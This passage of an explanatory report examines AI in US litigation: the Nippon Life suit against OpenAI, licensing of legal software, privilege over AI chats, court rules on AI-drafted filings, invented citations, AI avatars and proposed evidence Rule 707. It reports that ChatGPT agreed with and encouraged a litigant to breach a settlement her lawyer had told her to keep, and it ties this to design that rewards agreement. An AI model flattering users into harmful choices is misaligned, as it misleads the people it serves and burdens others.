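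Nippon replied that it is suing OpenAI, not ChatGPT. In its answering brief, which Kalish describes, Nippon argues that a manufacturer is responsible for its tools under product liability law. It also argues that OpenAI showed its intent in how it trained the model, and that OpenAI knew about Dela Torre's chats because it monitors conversations. Nippon cites Gervais and Nay's work on machine intent, and OpenAI answers that persistence isn't the same as wanting a result. The case was still pending in October 2026.

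Kalish accuses OpenAI of contradicting itself by saying that ChatGPT is good at legal work but merely predicts words, but these two statements are compatible. A book of legal forms can be very useful without knowing or wanting anything. It is harder to accept that ChatGPT uses no "degree of legal knowledge or skill" when it can pick the right procedural rule for someone's complaint and write a motion under it. OpenAI would have a stronger argument if it said only that ChatGPT has no intentions.

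The lack of intent matters for only some of the claims. Interference with a contract requires knowledge and intent, and Nippon's own account of abuse of process extends liability to those who "knowingly participated". Since OpenAI is the defendant, the question is what OpenAI knew and intended. Nippon's theory is that OpenAI learned about the settlement when Dela Torre typed it into ChatGPT. By that reasoning, an email company knows about every contract its customers attach to a message. Automated monitoring would add little support for Nippon's theory unless it brought her chats to an employee's attention.

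Nippon Life Insurance Company of America also alleges that ChatGPT encouraged Dela Torre to breach the settlement because OpenAI designs it to keep people chatting. A design that rewards agreement could explain the gaslighting answer, but it is very different from a plan to break insurance settlements. To argue that software makers can be liable for interference, Nippon relies on a case about a bot that played World of Warcraft automatically. The bot's seller had designed it for that one game, whose terms banned it. ChatGPT has many uses, most of which don't breach anyone's contract.

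The unlicensed-practice claim is different, because the parts of the Attorney Act that Nippon quotes don't mention knowledge or intent. A friend who read the lawyer's letter, told Dela Torre to distrust it and wrote her motion would probably have broken the law, however innocently. OpenAI can't gain much by arguing that ChatGPT isn't a person, since companies usually count as persons in law. Its better argument is that a self-represented litigant may use tools. But the right to represent oneself doesn't include a right to an unlicensed ghostwriter, so the court would still have to decide whether ChatGPT is more like the friend or a book of forms. ChatGPT did what the friend would have done, but no human at OpenAI made any judgement about her case.

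Even if ChatGPT did practise law, it isn't obvious that Nippon should be compensated for it. The Act treats an offender as guilty of contempt of court, which is an offence against the court. The Act exists mainly to protect clients from bad lawyers, and Nippon was the opponent.

OpenAI's rules complicate its defence. ABA Journal's *OpenAI sued for practicing law without a license* notes that the rules forbid using ChatGPT for legal advice unless a licensed professional is involved. Nippon says OpenAI added this ban in October 2025, after many of Dela Torre's filings. A lawyer quoted by Bayles expects the ban to protect OpenAI from liability involving future users. That may be right, but OpenAI can't rely too heavily on the ban while praising ChatGPT for helping people who don't have lawyers.

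### LegalZoom and DoNotPay

Courts have faced a simpler version of this question. In *Janson v. LegalZoom*, customers in Missouri argued that LegalZoom, which sells wills, company documents and other legal papers online, was practicing law without a license. Customers answered questions, software put the answers into a template, and employees who weren't lawyers checked the result for spelling and completeness.

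In 2011 a federal judge let most of the case go ahead. The judge distinguished LegalZoom from a shop that sells blank forms, because LegalZoom delivered a finished document. The judge wrote, in a passage Bayles quotes, that using a computer program instead of pen and paper "does not change the essence of the transaction". The parties settled, so no jury decided whether LegalZoom had broken the law.

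Nippon can cite *Janson* because ChatGPT tailors documents far more than LegalZoom's templates did, but OpenAI can respond that LegalZoom had human employees working on each document and that the people suing were customers who had paid for the service.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer-protection law, took another approach with DoNotPay, a company that advertised "the world's first robot lawyer". In 2024 the FTC accused it of deceiving customers, because it had never tested whether its software performed as well as a human lawyer or hired lawyers to check the output's quality. The company agreed to pay $193,000, notify past subscribers and stop making such claims without evidence. The FTC finalised the order in early 2025.

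The FTC only had to decide whether the advertising was true, not what counts as practising law. That makes its approach much easier to apply to AI agents, and it works in every state. But it can't be used against a provider that makes no promises. If a chatbot states that it isn't a lawyer and then writes a terrible motion, the user has received bad help but hasn't necessarily been deceived.

### Should licensing rules apply to software?

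The argument for licensing is that clients often can't tell good legal advice from bad until it's too late. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT-Drafted Legal Filings Could Drown Unprepared Companies* (2026) says that licensing maintains standards and protects the public from abuse and fraud. A licensed lawyer has passed an exam, owes duties to the client, and can lose the licence.

The bar exam is no longer much of an obstacle. Nippon Life Insurance Company of America itself says that ChatGPT scored 297 on the Uniform Bar Examination, and Illinois requires 266. A more important difference is that lawyers have reasons to give unwelcome answers, while chatbots tend to agree with whoever is asking. Angela Tripp of the Legal Services Corporation, which funds civil legal aid, told Bayles that legal aid lawyers spend all day telling people "No, you can't do that". Dela Torre's lawyer told her no and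 ChatGPT told her yes, and the lawyer's prediction was right.

Those who would exempt software point out that most people with a civil case have no lawyer. People have no general right to a free lawyer in American civil cases. In 2022 the Legal Services Corporation reported that it gets 1.9 million requests for help a year and turns down half of them for lack of resources. Stanford law professor David Engstrom told Bayles that licensing can also become a way for a profession to protect its earnings. He thinks policymakers should consider people whose only alternative to an imperfect tool is no help.

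Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* describes Nippon's suit as ironic because a large insurer is trying to recover the costs of a dispute with someone who "reached for the only legal resource she could access". That description fits many tenants, but Dela Torre had lawyers and fired them.

One side compares AI with a competent lawyer, who would serve people better than a chatbot that flatters its users. The other compares it with having no legal help, and a chatbot may be better than that as long as it doesn't talk people into cases they would have been better off dropping. Aubrie Souza of the National Center for State Courts worries about this, and told Bayles that "access to bad legal help isn't really access to justice". How often AI leaves unrepresented people worse off is an empirical question that one unusual lawsuit can't settle.

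Neither comparison includes the other party's costs. Nippon says it spent about $300,000 responding to Dela Torre, and it might have spent nearly as much if ChatGPT's help had been competent but relentless. Licensing is poorly suited to this problem, which judges can already address directly by punishing baseless filings and requiring a persistent litigant to get permission before filing more.

Licensing rules also face a free-speech objection, because legal advice is speech. Upsolve, a nonprofit, wanted to train non-lawyers to help New Yorkers respond to debt-collection suits. A federal judge blocked the state from enforcing its licensing rules against the programme in 2022, but an appeals court overturned that order in 2025 and said the rules only had to pass a less demanding constitutional test than the one the judge had applied. Providers of AI agents therefore can't count on the First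 Amendment to exempt them from licensing rules.

### Safe harbours and licensing experiments

Some states have exempted legal software that meets certain conditions. In 1999 a federal judge in Texas ruled that a program called Quicken Family Lawyer amounted to practising law. The state legislature responded within months by allowing such software as long as it carries a clear notice that it is no substitute for a lawyer's advice. An AI provider could meet that condition with a line of text on the screen, but this would do little to help someone in Dela Torre's position.

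North Carolina's 2016 law on websites that generate legal documents is stricter. A lawyer licensed in the state has to review each template, and the company may not disclaim liability to its customers. The review rule doesn't suit a chatbot, which writes each document from scratch without templates. The liability rule does, because a provider that had to pay its users for careless legal advice would have a reason to make its agent say "no" more often.

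Utah and Arizona changed their licensing systems instead. In 2020 Utah's supreme court opened a "sandbox", a supervised trial in which companies could apply to offer legal services through non-lawyers or software. Participants had to report data on their services and complaints. In 2021 Arizona began to let non-lawyers own law firms, though these firms still need a lawyer to oversee their compliance with the rules. Arizona also licenses paraprofessionals to represent clients in some simpler cases.

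In 2022, Engstrom and colleagues at Stanford studied the first few dozen companies in the two states and found little evidence of harm to consumers. This is encouraging but provides limited evidence about AI agents, because lawyers still did much of the work and few of the companies let software advise people on its own. Complaints also undercount bad advice, because a tenant who loses a case may never learn that a better argument existed. By early 2025, Arizona had licensed more than 100 firms, while Utah's programme had shrunk after the court tightened its entry conditions.

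New York legislators have considered a bill that would bar chatbots from posing as licensed professionals and let affected users sue the companies behind them, according to *OpenAI Sued for Unauthorized Practice of Law via ChatGPT*. Letting users sue makes more sense than relying on their opponents to sue. But a ban on posing as a lawyer would have much the same gap as the FTC's approach, because a chatbot can give personal legal advice while saying that it isn't a lawyer.

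### Talking to an AI agent is not talking to a lawyer

Attorney-client privilege usually protects what clients tell their lawyers in confidence to get legal advice, so the other side can't demand to see it. The work-product doctrine separately protects material that people prepare for a lawsuit. Someone who plans a case with an AI agent may have neither protection.

Prosecutors accused Bradley Heppner, a former company chairman, of defrauding investors of more than $150 million. After learning that he was a target of the investigation, Heppner used Anthropic's chatbot Claude to write reports on his possible defence, and later shared them with his lawyers. FBI agents found about 31 documents recording these exchanges when they searched his home.

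In *United States of America v. Bradley Heppner*, Judge Rakoff (2026) ruled that prosecutors could read Heppner's chats with Claude. Claude isn't a lawyer, so these weren't conversations between a client and a lawyer. They weren't confidential either, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to use the chats for training and disclose them to third parties, including government authorities. The chats didn't become privileged when Heppner later sent them to his lawyers. He also lost privilege over anything his lawyers had told him that he then typed into Claude.

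Rakoff also rejected the work-product argument, because Heppner had acted on his own initiative and the documents didn't reveal his lawyers' strategy. Rakoff wrote that if the lawyers had told Heppner to use Claude, it might "arguably" have functioned like an expert who assists a lawyer, and communications with such an expert can be privileged.

Two other federal judges have protected AI chats as work product. In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a Michigan case, the defendants demanded everything about a self-represented woman's use of AI in her lawsuit. She replied that they "cannot discover what I think", according to *An Overview of GenAI Issues in the Courtroom*, and the judge agreed with her on the same day Rakoff first ruled against Heppner. In March 2026, Colorado judge Dominguez Braswell (2026) also protected a self-represented litigant's use of AI in *Archie Morgan v. V2X, Inc*. But the litigant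 had to name the AI tool, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *A Federal Court Charts a Path on AI* (2026), and the judge restricted the use of AI with confidential material from the case.

The outcomes are easier to reconcile than the reasoning, because Heppner had lawyers and faced criminal charges, while the other two represented themselves in civil cases, where the federal rules expressly protect documents that a party prepares. The judges disagreed more seriously about what an AI system is. Paul, Weiss' *Federal Courts Reach Different Outcomes* explains that the Michigan judge called AI programs "tools, not persons", so using one didn't give up the protection, whereas Rakoff treated typing into Claude as telling a third party. None of the three rulings gives AI chats attorney-client privilege.

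The landlords' association is closer to Heppner's position, because it can't represent itself. Suppose the director asks the agent for the weakest points in the planned lawsuit, and it answers that the boiler figures are unreliable. The association could argue that the civil rules protect this exchange, but a judge who followed Rakoff might let the regulator's lawyers read it. The director would be safer hiring a lawyer first and letting the lawyer decide what to ask the agent. Even then, anything the agent wrote for the lobbying campaign rather than the lawsuit would probably have no work-product protection.

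## What must a litigant tell the court about AI-written filings?

In many American courts, a litigant doesn't have to mention AI. Some judges require people to disclose that AI helped write a filing, some require a promise that a person checked it, and a few have banned AI. But anyone who signs a filing in federal court, with or without a lawyer, already vouches for its contents. A judge can fine the signer for citing an invented case, even if the signer believed it was real.

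### How many filings AI helps to write

Stanford researchers collected complaints, the documents that start lawsuits, from four state courts. In Santa Clara County, California, the share of complaints with signs of AI-assisted drafting rose from almost zero in 2022 to more than a third in 2026, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses*. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026) reports that San Francisco's share was also over a third and that the figures exclude debt-collection cases.

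The rise was steepest among people without lawyers. In Santa Clara, 19% of their complaints showed signs of AI in 2024 and 72% in 2026, compared with about a third of lawyers' complaints, according to Focal News' *Stanford Study Finds AI Use in Bay Area Civil Lawsuits Surged* (2026). Even so, lawyers probably filed most of the AI-assisted complaints. If 40% of all complaints showed signs of AI, for example, then self-represented people filed only about one complaint in six, and lawyers filed more than two-thirds of the AI-assisted ones.

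These numbers depend heavily on method. One detector flagged from 10% to 98% of the same Santa Clara complaints, depending on its settings. The researchers therefore calibrated their detectors with nearly 1,000 filings in which judges had found fake citations, since AI had almost certainly helped write those. They then estimated how many new complaints looked more like those filings than like ones from before ChatGPT. This method estimates AI use across a whole court but can't establish whether AI helped write a particular complaint. It may also miss careful users, because people who file fake citations are probably less careful.

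In *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, Shah and Levy (2026) ran a random sample of 200 federal complaints from each year between 2019 and 2026 through Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text. It flagged 1% of the complaints from 2023 and 18% of those from early 2026. It flagged only one of the 800 complaints from 2019 to 2022, so false alarms can't explain the rise. Because the samples were small, the true share for 2026 could be anywhere from about 13% to 24%.

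The 18% figure includes complaints filed by lawyers, although Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, which criticises the study, wrongly describes the sample as filings by self-represented people. The figure may well be too low, because the public archive behind the sample has too few complaints from people without lawyers. Stanford HAI also reports that Pangram and another detector either failed to spot AI in court filings or needed extensive tuning.

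*The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) looked only at self-represented people, using 12,842 federal complaints from civil rights cases and a group of other statutory cases. The study scored each complaint on how uniform its sentence lengths were, how varied its vocabulary was, and how often it used words typical of AI writing, rather than using a commercial detector. Some people wrote that way before ChatGPT, so the study counted only the increase over the earlier level. That increase was 13.9% of complaints written from scratch and 4.3% of those on standard court forms. The score can't show that any particular person used AI.

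### Whether AI helps people win

Nobody has shown that using AI to write filings helps litigants win. In Cohen-Sasson's study, complaints flagged as AI-written cited more law, but judges dismissed 61.1% of them, compared with 53.6% of the unflagged ones. The win rate was 6.4% for flagged complaints and 8.4% for unflagged ones, but so few cases reached a clear judgment that this difference could easily be chance.

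This doesn't show that AI hurt anyone's case. AI may have helped people file weak claims that they would otherwise have dropped, or that every lawyer they asked had turned down. A study would have to compare similar people with similar claims, some with AI and some without, to find out whether AI helps people's cases.

Shah and Levy found little overall change in case outcomes. Among self-represented cases that ended within 180 days, judges dismissed about 60% before ChatGPT and 63% after it, and settlements rose from about 20% to 23%. Because there were more cases, the number of settlements within 180 days rose from roughly 390 a quarter to more than 900, although the data don't show how much anyone received.

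The number of federal civil cases with a self-represented party, excluding prisoners' cases, rose from an average of 23,210 a year before fiscal 2023 to 41,490 in fiscal 2025, but AI may not be the main cause. Georgetown Law suggests household debt and the federal government's retreat from consumer and civil rights enforcement as other explanations. Cohen-Sasson found that the share of self-represented plaintiffs with fee waivers, which courts give to people who can't afford to pay, fell from 42.3% to 35.9%. That makes debt a less convincing explanation, but the enforcement explanation is harder to rule out.

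### What a signature already promises

Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a lawyer, or the party if there is no lawyer, to sign every pleading and motion. Whoever presents the document to the court certifies that they have made "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances" and aren't filing it to harass someone or cause delay. They also certify that its legal arguments rest on existing law or a serious case for changing it, and that its factual claims have evidence behind them or probably will after further investigation.

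Rule 11 sets an objective test, so sincerity isn't a defence. A landlord who believes an invented case is real has still broken the rule if a reasonable person would have looked it up. Someone who signs a court filing without reading it has also broken the rule by not checking, so Rule 11 covers much of the conduct that criminal law misses because it requires knowledge.

Mohamed and Curran (2026) note in *When AI-Generated Letters, Complaints, and Claims Become Litigation Pressure* that Rule 11 also binds people who represent themselves, though courts often give them more leeway. New York has a similar rule for its state courts, according to *From Process to Evidence* (2026).

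An opponent who wants a judge to impose a penalty under Rule 11 must first give the signer 21 days to withdraw the document, although judges can also impose one on their own. The penalty can be no more severe than needed to deter people from repeating the conduct.

### When the agent drafts and files

Since the landlords' association has to use a lawyer, the lawyer's signature is the one that counts. In 1989 the Supreme Court described the signer's responsibility as personal and impossible to delegate, so a lawyer who clicks "approve" without reading the complaint has vouched for it without checking it.

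In federal court, a filing made through someone's electronic account counts as signed if that person authorised it and their name is in the signature block. This rule is harder to apply when a lawyer gives an agent the account password and tells it to file whatever the case needs. If the agent then files a brief, the lawyer could argue that they never authorised that particular one. If that were right, the brief would be unsigned, and the court would have to strike it unless someone promptly signed it. A judge would probably reject this argument, because it would let the lawyer keep the briefs that worked and disown the rest.

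An AI agent may be unable to file documents on its own for someone without a lawyer, because self-represented litigants may file electronically in federal court only if a local rule or a judge allows it. Otherwise, someone has to print the document and take or mail it to the courthouse.

Rule 11 doesn't explicitly require a human to do the checking, so having a second AI system look up every citation might count as a reasonable inquiry. It could be more thorough than a tired tenant. But UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found that AI legal research tools gave invented or misleading answers 17% to 33% of the time, even when they searched real databases. Those figures are old by AI standards. Checking that a case supports the argument is also much harder than checking that it exists, and a tenant may not be able to do that even with software.

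### What courts ask for beyond a signature

Many courts have added no rules for AI-written filings. North Carolina's Supreme Court has no rule on AI, and only one trial court district in the state has issued an order, according to Denning's *Artificial Intelligence, Local Orders, and the Courts*. In 2023 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, proposed making litigants certify either that they hadn't used generative AI or that a human had checked its text, but it dropped the proposal the next year. England's High Court also relied on existing duties in June 2025, when it warned lawyers that citing fake cases could lead to contempt proceedings.

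Other courts require disclosure. In the federal courts of northern Texas, anyone who files a brief written with generative AI must disclose this on the first page, under a separate heading. Canada's Federal Court, in a notice it first issued in 2023, asks parties, including those who represent themselves, to declare if a document contains AI-generated content.

Certification goes further than disclosure because someone must promise that they checked the filing. Nina Wang, a federal judge in Colorado, requires every filer to confirm that a person reviewed any AI-drafted language and that the citations are real. The state trial courts in Florida's Miami-Dade and Broward counties require both disclosure and certification from lawyers and self-represented people. New York's court system discourages disclosure rules, according to the think tank R Street, but offers judges a model rule under which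 filing a document certifies that the filer has reviewed any AI-generated text.

Outright bans are the least common response. Michael Newman, a federal judge in Ohio, issued a standing order in 2023 that forbade lawyers and self-represented parties to use AI to prepare filings, with an exception for search engines. In February 2025, a partial ban took effect in the Supreme Court of New South Wales, in Australia. It barred people from using generative AI to produce the content of affidavits and witness statements, which are supposed to contain what the witness knows. People could still use AI for written arguments if the author verified the citations without relying solely on AI.

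Of these, certification seems the most useful. It largely repeats Rule 11, but most tenants have never heard of that rule, and a form with the question "Did you look up each of these cases?" may prompt them to do it. A ban is hard to enforce and most hurts people who have no lawyer to write for them.

If 72% of self-represented complaints already show signs of AI, a disclosure notice on the first page tells the judge very little about which ones to worry about. Disclosure can also give opponents something to attack. Bot Mutiny's *DOJ Uses Pangram AI Detector Against Defense Attorneys* (2026) describes a Texas case over alleged illegal voting in which defence lawyers disclosed that AI had helped write parts of their filings. Prosecutors ran the filings through Pangram, an AI detector, and called the result "defense by ChatGPT". The lawyers said they had used AI because they were short of time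 after one of them had a medical emergency. Seeing this happen might make other lawyers hesitate to disclose their use of AI.

### Invented cases and what they cost

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a database of legal decisions about AI-generated falsehoods in filings, mostly fake citations. It had reached 2,334 cases worldwide by late November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). The true number of filings with invented citations must be higher, because the database includes only the ones a court noticed and wrote about. Charlotin still thinks there aren't that many, "all things considered".

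The number of cases Charlotin logged fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, a decline Charlotin largely credits to better AI models and tools. The fourth quarter had only 117 by November 23, a pace of about 200 for the full quarter, but some recent decisions probably haven't reached the database yet. Dan Ho, a co-author of the Stanford study, worries about subtler errors, in which AI cites real cases for an argument that nobody should rely on. These errors take longer to find, and no database counts them.

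The largest penalties have gone to lawyers. In March 2026 a federal court ordered a lawyer in Oregon to pay $109,700 in sanctions and costs, possibly a record, according to OPB's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026). Judges can also remove a lawyer from a case. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports that a federal judge in Massachusetts removed a California lawyer over three filings with fictitious citations and ordered the lawyer to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs.

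Self-represented people are usually fined less, if at all. A Missouri appeals court fined one $10,000 and a federal court in Michigan fined another $2,900, according to Pierga (2026), in *GPT, Esquire*. In January 2026 the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court in Chicago, declined to punish a man it suspected of citing invented cases, but reminded litigants that "Accuracy and honesty matter." Strom (2026), in *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs*, counted at least 24 self-represented Americans in Charlotin's database who had been fined by March 2026. That is a small number, given that people without lawyers account for most of the American cases, according to an analysis by Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford quoted by Willison (2025).

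Some leniency makes sense for litigants without a lawyer. A lawyer has the training and the databases to check a citation, while a tenant may not know that a chatbot can invent one. Not knowing is a much weaker excuse after a judge has pointed out the first fake case.

### SEC v. Brown

Most of this evidence involves people who ask a chatbot for text. Matthew Brown, who represented himself for most of a lawsuit brought against him by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), used AI much more extensively. In his article about the case, he describes a network of commercial language models, document stores and specialised agents. According to the abstract, reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Brown on Agentic AI and Pro Se Federal Litigation* (2026), the system helped with research, drafting, exchanging evidence, preparing for depositions and testing his arguments for weaknesses.

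Brown lost the main part of the case when the judge ruled for the SEC on liability, at least in part, without a trial. The judge hadn't decided on remedies by late September 2026. Brown concedes that the case doesn't show AI can replace a lawyer. He also writes that the software's low price hid how much of his own time and technical skill the work took, and how large the risk of errors was.

The account comes from a defendant with an obvious interest in how people see the case, although he says he separated court records from his own recollections. It is good evidence that one technically skilled person could use agents at nearly every stage of a federal lawsuit. It is much weaker evidence of what a typical tenant could do, and it can't show whether Brown would have done better with a lawyer or worse without AI.

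### Who pays for the extra filings

AI has increased the activity within lawsuits as well as their number. Shah and Levy counted entries on court dockets, the official lists of everything that happens in a case. Self-represented cases generated an average of 16.9 entries in their first 180 days before ChatGPT and 23.3 by the second quarter of 2025. Together with the growth in the number of cases, this raised the total number of entries per court by 158%. Entries also rose in cases with lawyers on both sides, from 18.2 to 22.5.

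Opponents have to read and answer many of these filings. Kristin White, a lawyer who defends employers, told Strom that cases against self-represented plaintiffs cost 10% to 15% more than typical employment claims. Another defence lawyer, Minh Vu, described getting responses to filings within an hour. Both lawyers represent the businesses being sued, and they are probably more likely to remember the difficult cases.

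Judges have mixed experiences with AI-assisted cases. Many, including Dominguez Braswell, the Colorado judge who protected a litigant's AI chats, find them easier to rule on, according to *How courts are coping with a flood of AI-generated lawsuits* (2026). But the number of judges is limited, and Arbel (2025) argues in *Judicial Economy in the Age of AI* that gains in access to the courts may be offset by losses in the delivery of justice. Shah and Levy found no sign of this in how long cases took through 2025.

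AI also benefits people who have no other help. Since 2017, New York City has guaranteed lawyers to low-income tenants facing eviction, yet up to half of them still come to court without one, a legal aid lawyer told the New York Times, according to The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution*. If AI helps such a tenant explain that the boiler was broken, six extra docket entries seem reasonable, though they are harder to justify if all six are the same motion.

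Courts already have ways to deal with the second kind of litigant. A vexatious-litigant order requires a person to get a judge's permission before filing new cases. In July 2026 a federal judge in Los Angeles imposed one on a man who had repeatedly sued over digital privacy. The order covers only new claims of that type, and he has appealed. Each side in an American case normally pays its own lawyers, but a judge can order a losing party that acted in bad faith to pay the winner's legal fees, and some laws add other exceptions. Maryland's consumer protection law, for example, lets a court charge a business's legal fees to a consumer who brought a frivolous case.

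Strom describes a case that tests both remedies. A self-represented man in China sued Verisign, which runs the .com registry, and the internet body ICANN over single-letter web addresses such as "a.com". He kept citing fake cases after apologising for them, and a judge ordered him to pay more than $66,000 of his opponents' legal fees. He appealed with a 456-page opening brief that includes motions the judge had already criticised for fake citations. He had said he was training five other people to sue the same companies with AI, and at least two more plaintiffs have since done so.

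A fee award does little to stop someone who can't or won't pay, and it could ruin an honest tenant who misjudged a claim. A vexatious-litigant order covers only the people it names, so it wouldn't stop others. It also usually comes after years of filings, and an order that restricts new cases doesn't prevent more motions in an existing one.

Judges could instead limit the number of motions in each case by requiring permission for any after, say, the tenth. Starting a federal lawsuit costs $405, but further motions are generally free, and AI has removed most of the work that used to limit them. The limit would apply to lawyers too, and courts wouldn't have to determine whether AI wrote a filing. The main risk is that a self-represented person would use all ten motions on minor complaints and have none left for an important one, so the judge would have to grant permission fairly readily.

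## Can an AI agent testify or speak at a hearing?

An AI agent can't testify in an American court, because a witness has to be a person. People may use AI to write or voice what they tell a judge or a committee, and they can sometimes offer an AI system's output as evidence. In the two best-known disputes so far, someone played a video in which the face on screen wasn't the scriptwriter's.

### What makes testimony usable

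The Federal Rules of Evidence require most witnesses to have personal knowledge of what they describe. A tenant who was in a flat in January can testify that it was freezing, but a cousin who heard about it over the phone generally can't. Witnesses must also swear or affirm that they will tell the truth. A witness who deliberately lies about something important commits perjury, which carries up to five years in federal prison. The other side's lawyer then cross-examines the witness, and might ask whether the tenant owned a thermometer or was behind on the rent.

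If an AI agent records the temperature from a thermometer in the flat, courts treat the record as an instrument reading that a person must bring to court and explain, not as testimony from personal knowledge, even though it would be more exact than the tenant's memory. A chatbot that states a building was cold is usually repeating text that someone else wrote or guessing from it. Software can output the words of an oath, but the oath adds nothing because software has no freedom or reputation to lose.

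It is less clear whether a lawyer can meaningfully cross-examine a chatbot. The lawyer can ask it the same question a thousand times with small changes, which no human witness would tolerate. But if the lawyer asks why it gave an earlier answer, the explanation is new text and may have little to do with how the software produced that answer. The chatbot may also agree with whichever lawyer questioned it last. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, written for the judges and lawyers who draft the federal evidence rules, assumes that nobody can cross-examine an AI process.

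### The avatar in a New York appeal

Legal argument isn't testimony, so the person arguing doesn't take an oath. In March 2025 Jerome Dewald, who was representing himself in an employment dispute, had permission to play a prerecorded video to a panel of New York appeal judges. Another man appeared on the screen and began the argument. When one of the judges asked if he was Dewald's lawyer, Dewald explained that he had generated the man with AI. The judges stopped the video at once and, as Pierga recounts, berated Dewald for not telling them beforehand.

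Dewald later told the Associated Press that he had expected the avatar to speak more fluently than he could. His aim was reasonable, and there is no sign that the software chose his arguments. His mistake was to ask for permission to show a video without mentioning that the speaker in it would be an avatar.

The judges might have refused even if he had told them. They hold oral argument largely to ask questions, and a recording can't answer them. A current AI agent could answer live, but it would then be deciding what to argue, which is a lawyer's work.

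### The video of Christopher Pelkey

In November 2021, Gabriel Horcasitas shot and killed Christopher Pelkey, who had got out of his truck at a red light in Arizona and walked towards Horcasitas's car. A jury convicted Horcasitas of manslaughter. At the sentencing in May 2025, Pelkey's family played an AI-generated video of Pelkey addressing Horcasitas. Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, wrote the script after struggling to work out what to say herself, according to the Copper Courier.

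The family was open about how it had made the video. WBHM's *After an Arizona man was shot, an AI video of him addresses* reports that the figure first introduced itself as a version of Pelkey "recreated through AI", then expressed forgiveness. *AI Video Pushes Boundaries Of Victim Impact Statements* (Martinson, 2025) reports that ten people had spoken before the video was played and nearly 50 had sent written statements. The judge praised the video and sentenced Horcasitas to ten and a half years.

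Horcasitas appealed. The state and the family replied that the video was clearly credited to Wales and was no different from other videos families show at sentencing, according to Mealey's *Admissibility Of AI Video Of Homicide Victim At Issue In Arizona Appeal* (2026). On September 30, 2026, the Arizona Court of Appeals upheld the conviction but threw out the sentence. The court found the video unreliable and concluded that the judge had relied on it, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Victim Video Voids Arizona Manslaughter Sentence* (2026). Horcasitas will get a new sentencing hearing.

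The family's argument was reasonable. A victim impact statement is not testimony about the crime, and judges at sentencing hear much that they would keep from a jury. According to the family's lawyer, Arizona also lets victims give these statements in any digital format. It is also strange that a message of forgiveness could have lengthened Horcasitas's sentence, although a forgiving victim may make a killing seem worse.

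Still, the court was probably right. The family disclosed at the start of the video how they had made it, but that couldn't establish that Pelkey would have said any of it. If Wales had told the judge that her brother was a forgiving man, the judge could have weighed that as a sister's opinion. The same opinion sounds like Pelkey's own statement when it is delivered with his face and voice, and nobody can ask him about it. The script even had the figure call the video "a true representation" of who Pelkey was, which only Wales could vouch for.

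The decision concerns sentencing in one state and doesn't settle what other courts should do, but it suggests that labelling a video as AI may not be enough when it attributes words to someone who never approved them. The landlords' association would have a similar problem if its agent made a video of a sick, elderly member pleading for an exemption from the heating rule, using a script the member had never seen. In California, knowingly using AI to fake a person's participation in this way would also break SB 1159.

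### AI output as evidence of a fact

Suppose a tenant sues a landlord over a broken boiler and gives an AI agent three months of gas-meter readings. The agent concludes that the boiler was off for 19 nights. The readings are ordinary evidence, but an engineer would normally testify to a conclusion like that.

If an engineer testified as an expert, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence would require the side calling the engineer to show that, more likely than not, the testimony will help the judge or jury, rests on enough facts, comes from reliable methods and applies those methods reliably to the case. An engineer who used AI would have to justify relying on it. But if the tenant only repeats the agent's conclusions on the stand, it isn't clear that Rule 702 applies, because the tenant isn't claiming to be an expert.

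The advisory committee tried to close this gap with a new Rule 707, which it published for comment in August 2025. The rule covered "machine-generated evidence" that a party offers without an expert and that "would be subject to Rule 702 if testified to by a witness". A judge could admit such evidence only if it passed Rule 702's four tests. The rule exempted the output of "simple scientific instruments", such as thermometers.

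The committee received 59 written comments on Rule 707 by the February 2026 deadline. Only three supported the rule as it stood, while 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. Many critics thought it covered too much. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a group that campaigns for free enterprise, objected that a computer printout is literally machine-generated evidence. The American Bar Association called the rule redundant because the existing expert rules already deal with sophisticated computer analysis, according to Lexvisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). The Justice Department told the committee it would rather have no rule, since litigants weren't yet offering AI evidence without experts.

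Federal public defenders disagreed, because they were already seeing this evidence in criminal cases. One of them, Nicole Owens, distinguished between software that copies the contents of a phone and an AI tool that searches the copy for patterns or relationships. The copy may not need an expert to explain it, but the AI tool is doing analysis that an expert would otherwise do. The American College of Trial Lawyers endorsed the rule for a similar reason, described in its *Presentation with Hank D Fellows Jr on Proposed FRE 707*.

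Other critics worried that Rule 707 would encourage people to offer AI evidence without an expert. Andrea Roth, a Berkeley law professor who advised the committee, replied that "the status quo already allows this", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. Her reply is a good answer to the claim that the rule would make things worse, but it doesn't show that the problem is common.

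In May 2026 the committee rewrote the rule. The new draft applies to "artificial intelligence" instead of "machine-generated" evidence, requires advance notice to the other side, and drops the exception for simple instruments. A party would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced its output. In exceptional circumstances a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing tests showing a low error rate.

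This would protect a defendant from a police officer who runs a facial recognition program without knowing how it works. It would be harder on the tenant, who might have to pay an engineer more than the rent in dispute. Most tenants' cases are in state courts, which the federal rules don't bind, but states often copy those rules. In a small civil case, a judge could reasonably be more willing to accept published test results for the tenant's software than the draft's phrase "exceptional circumstances" suggests.

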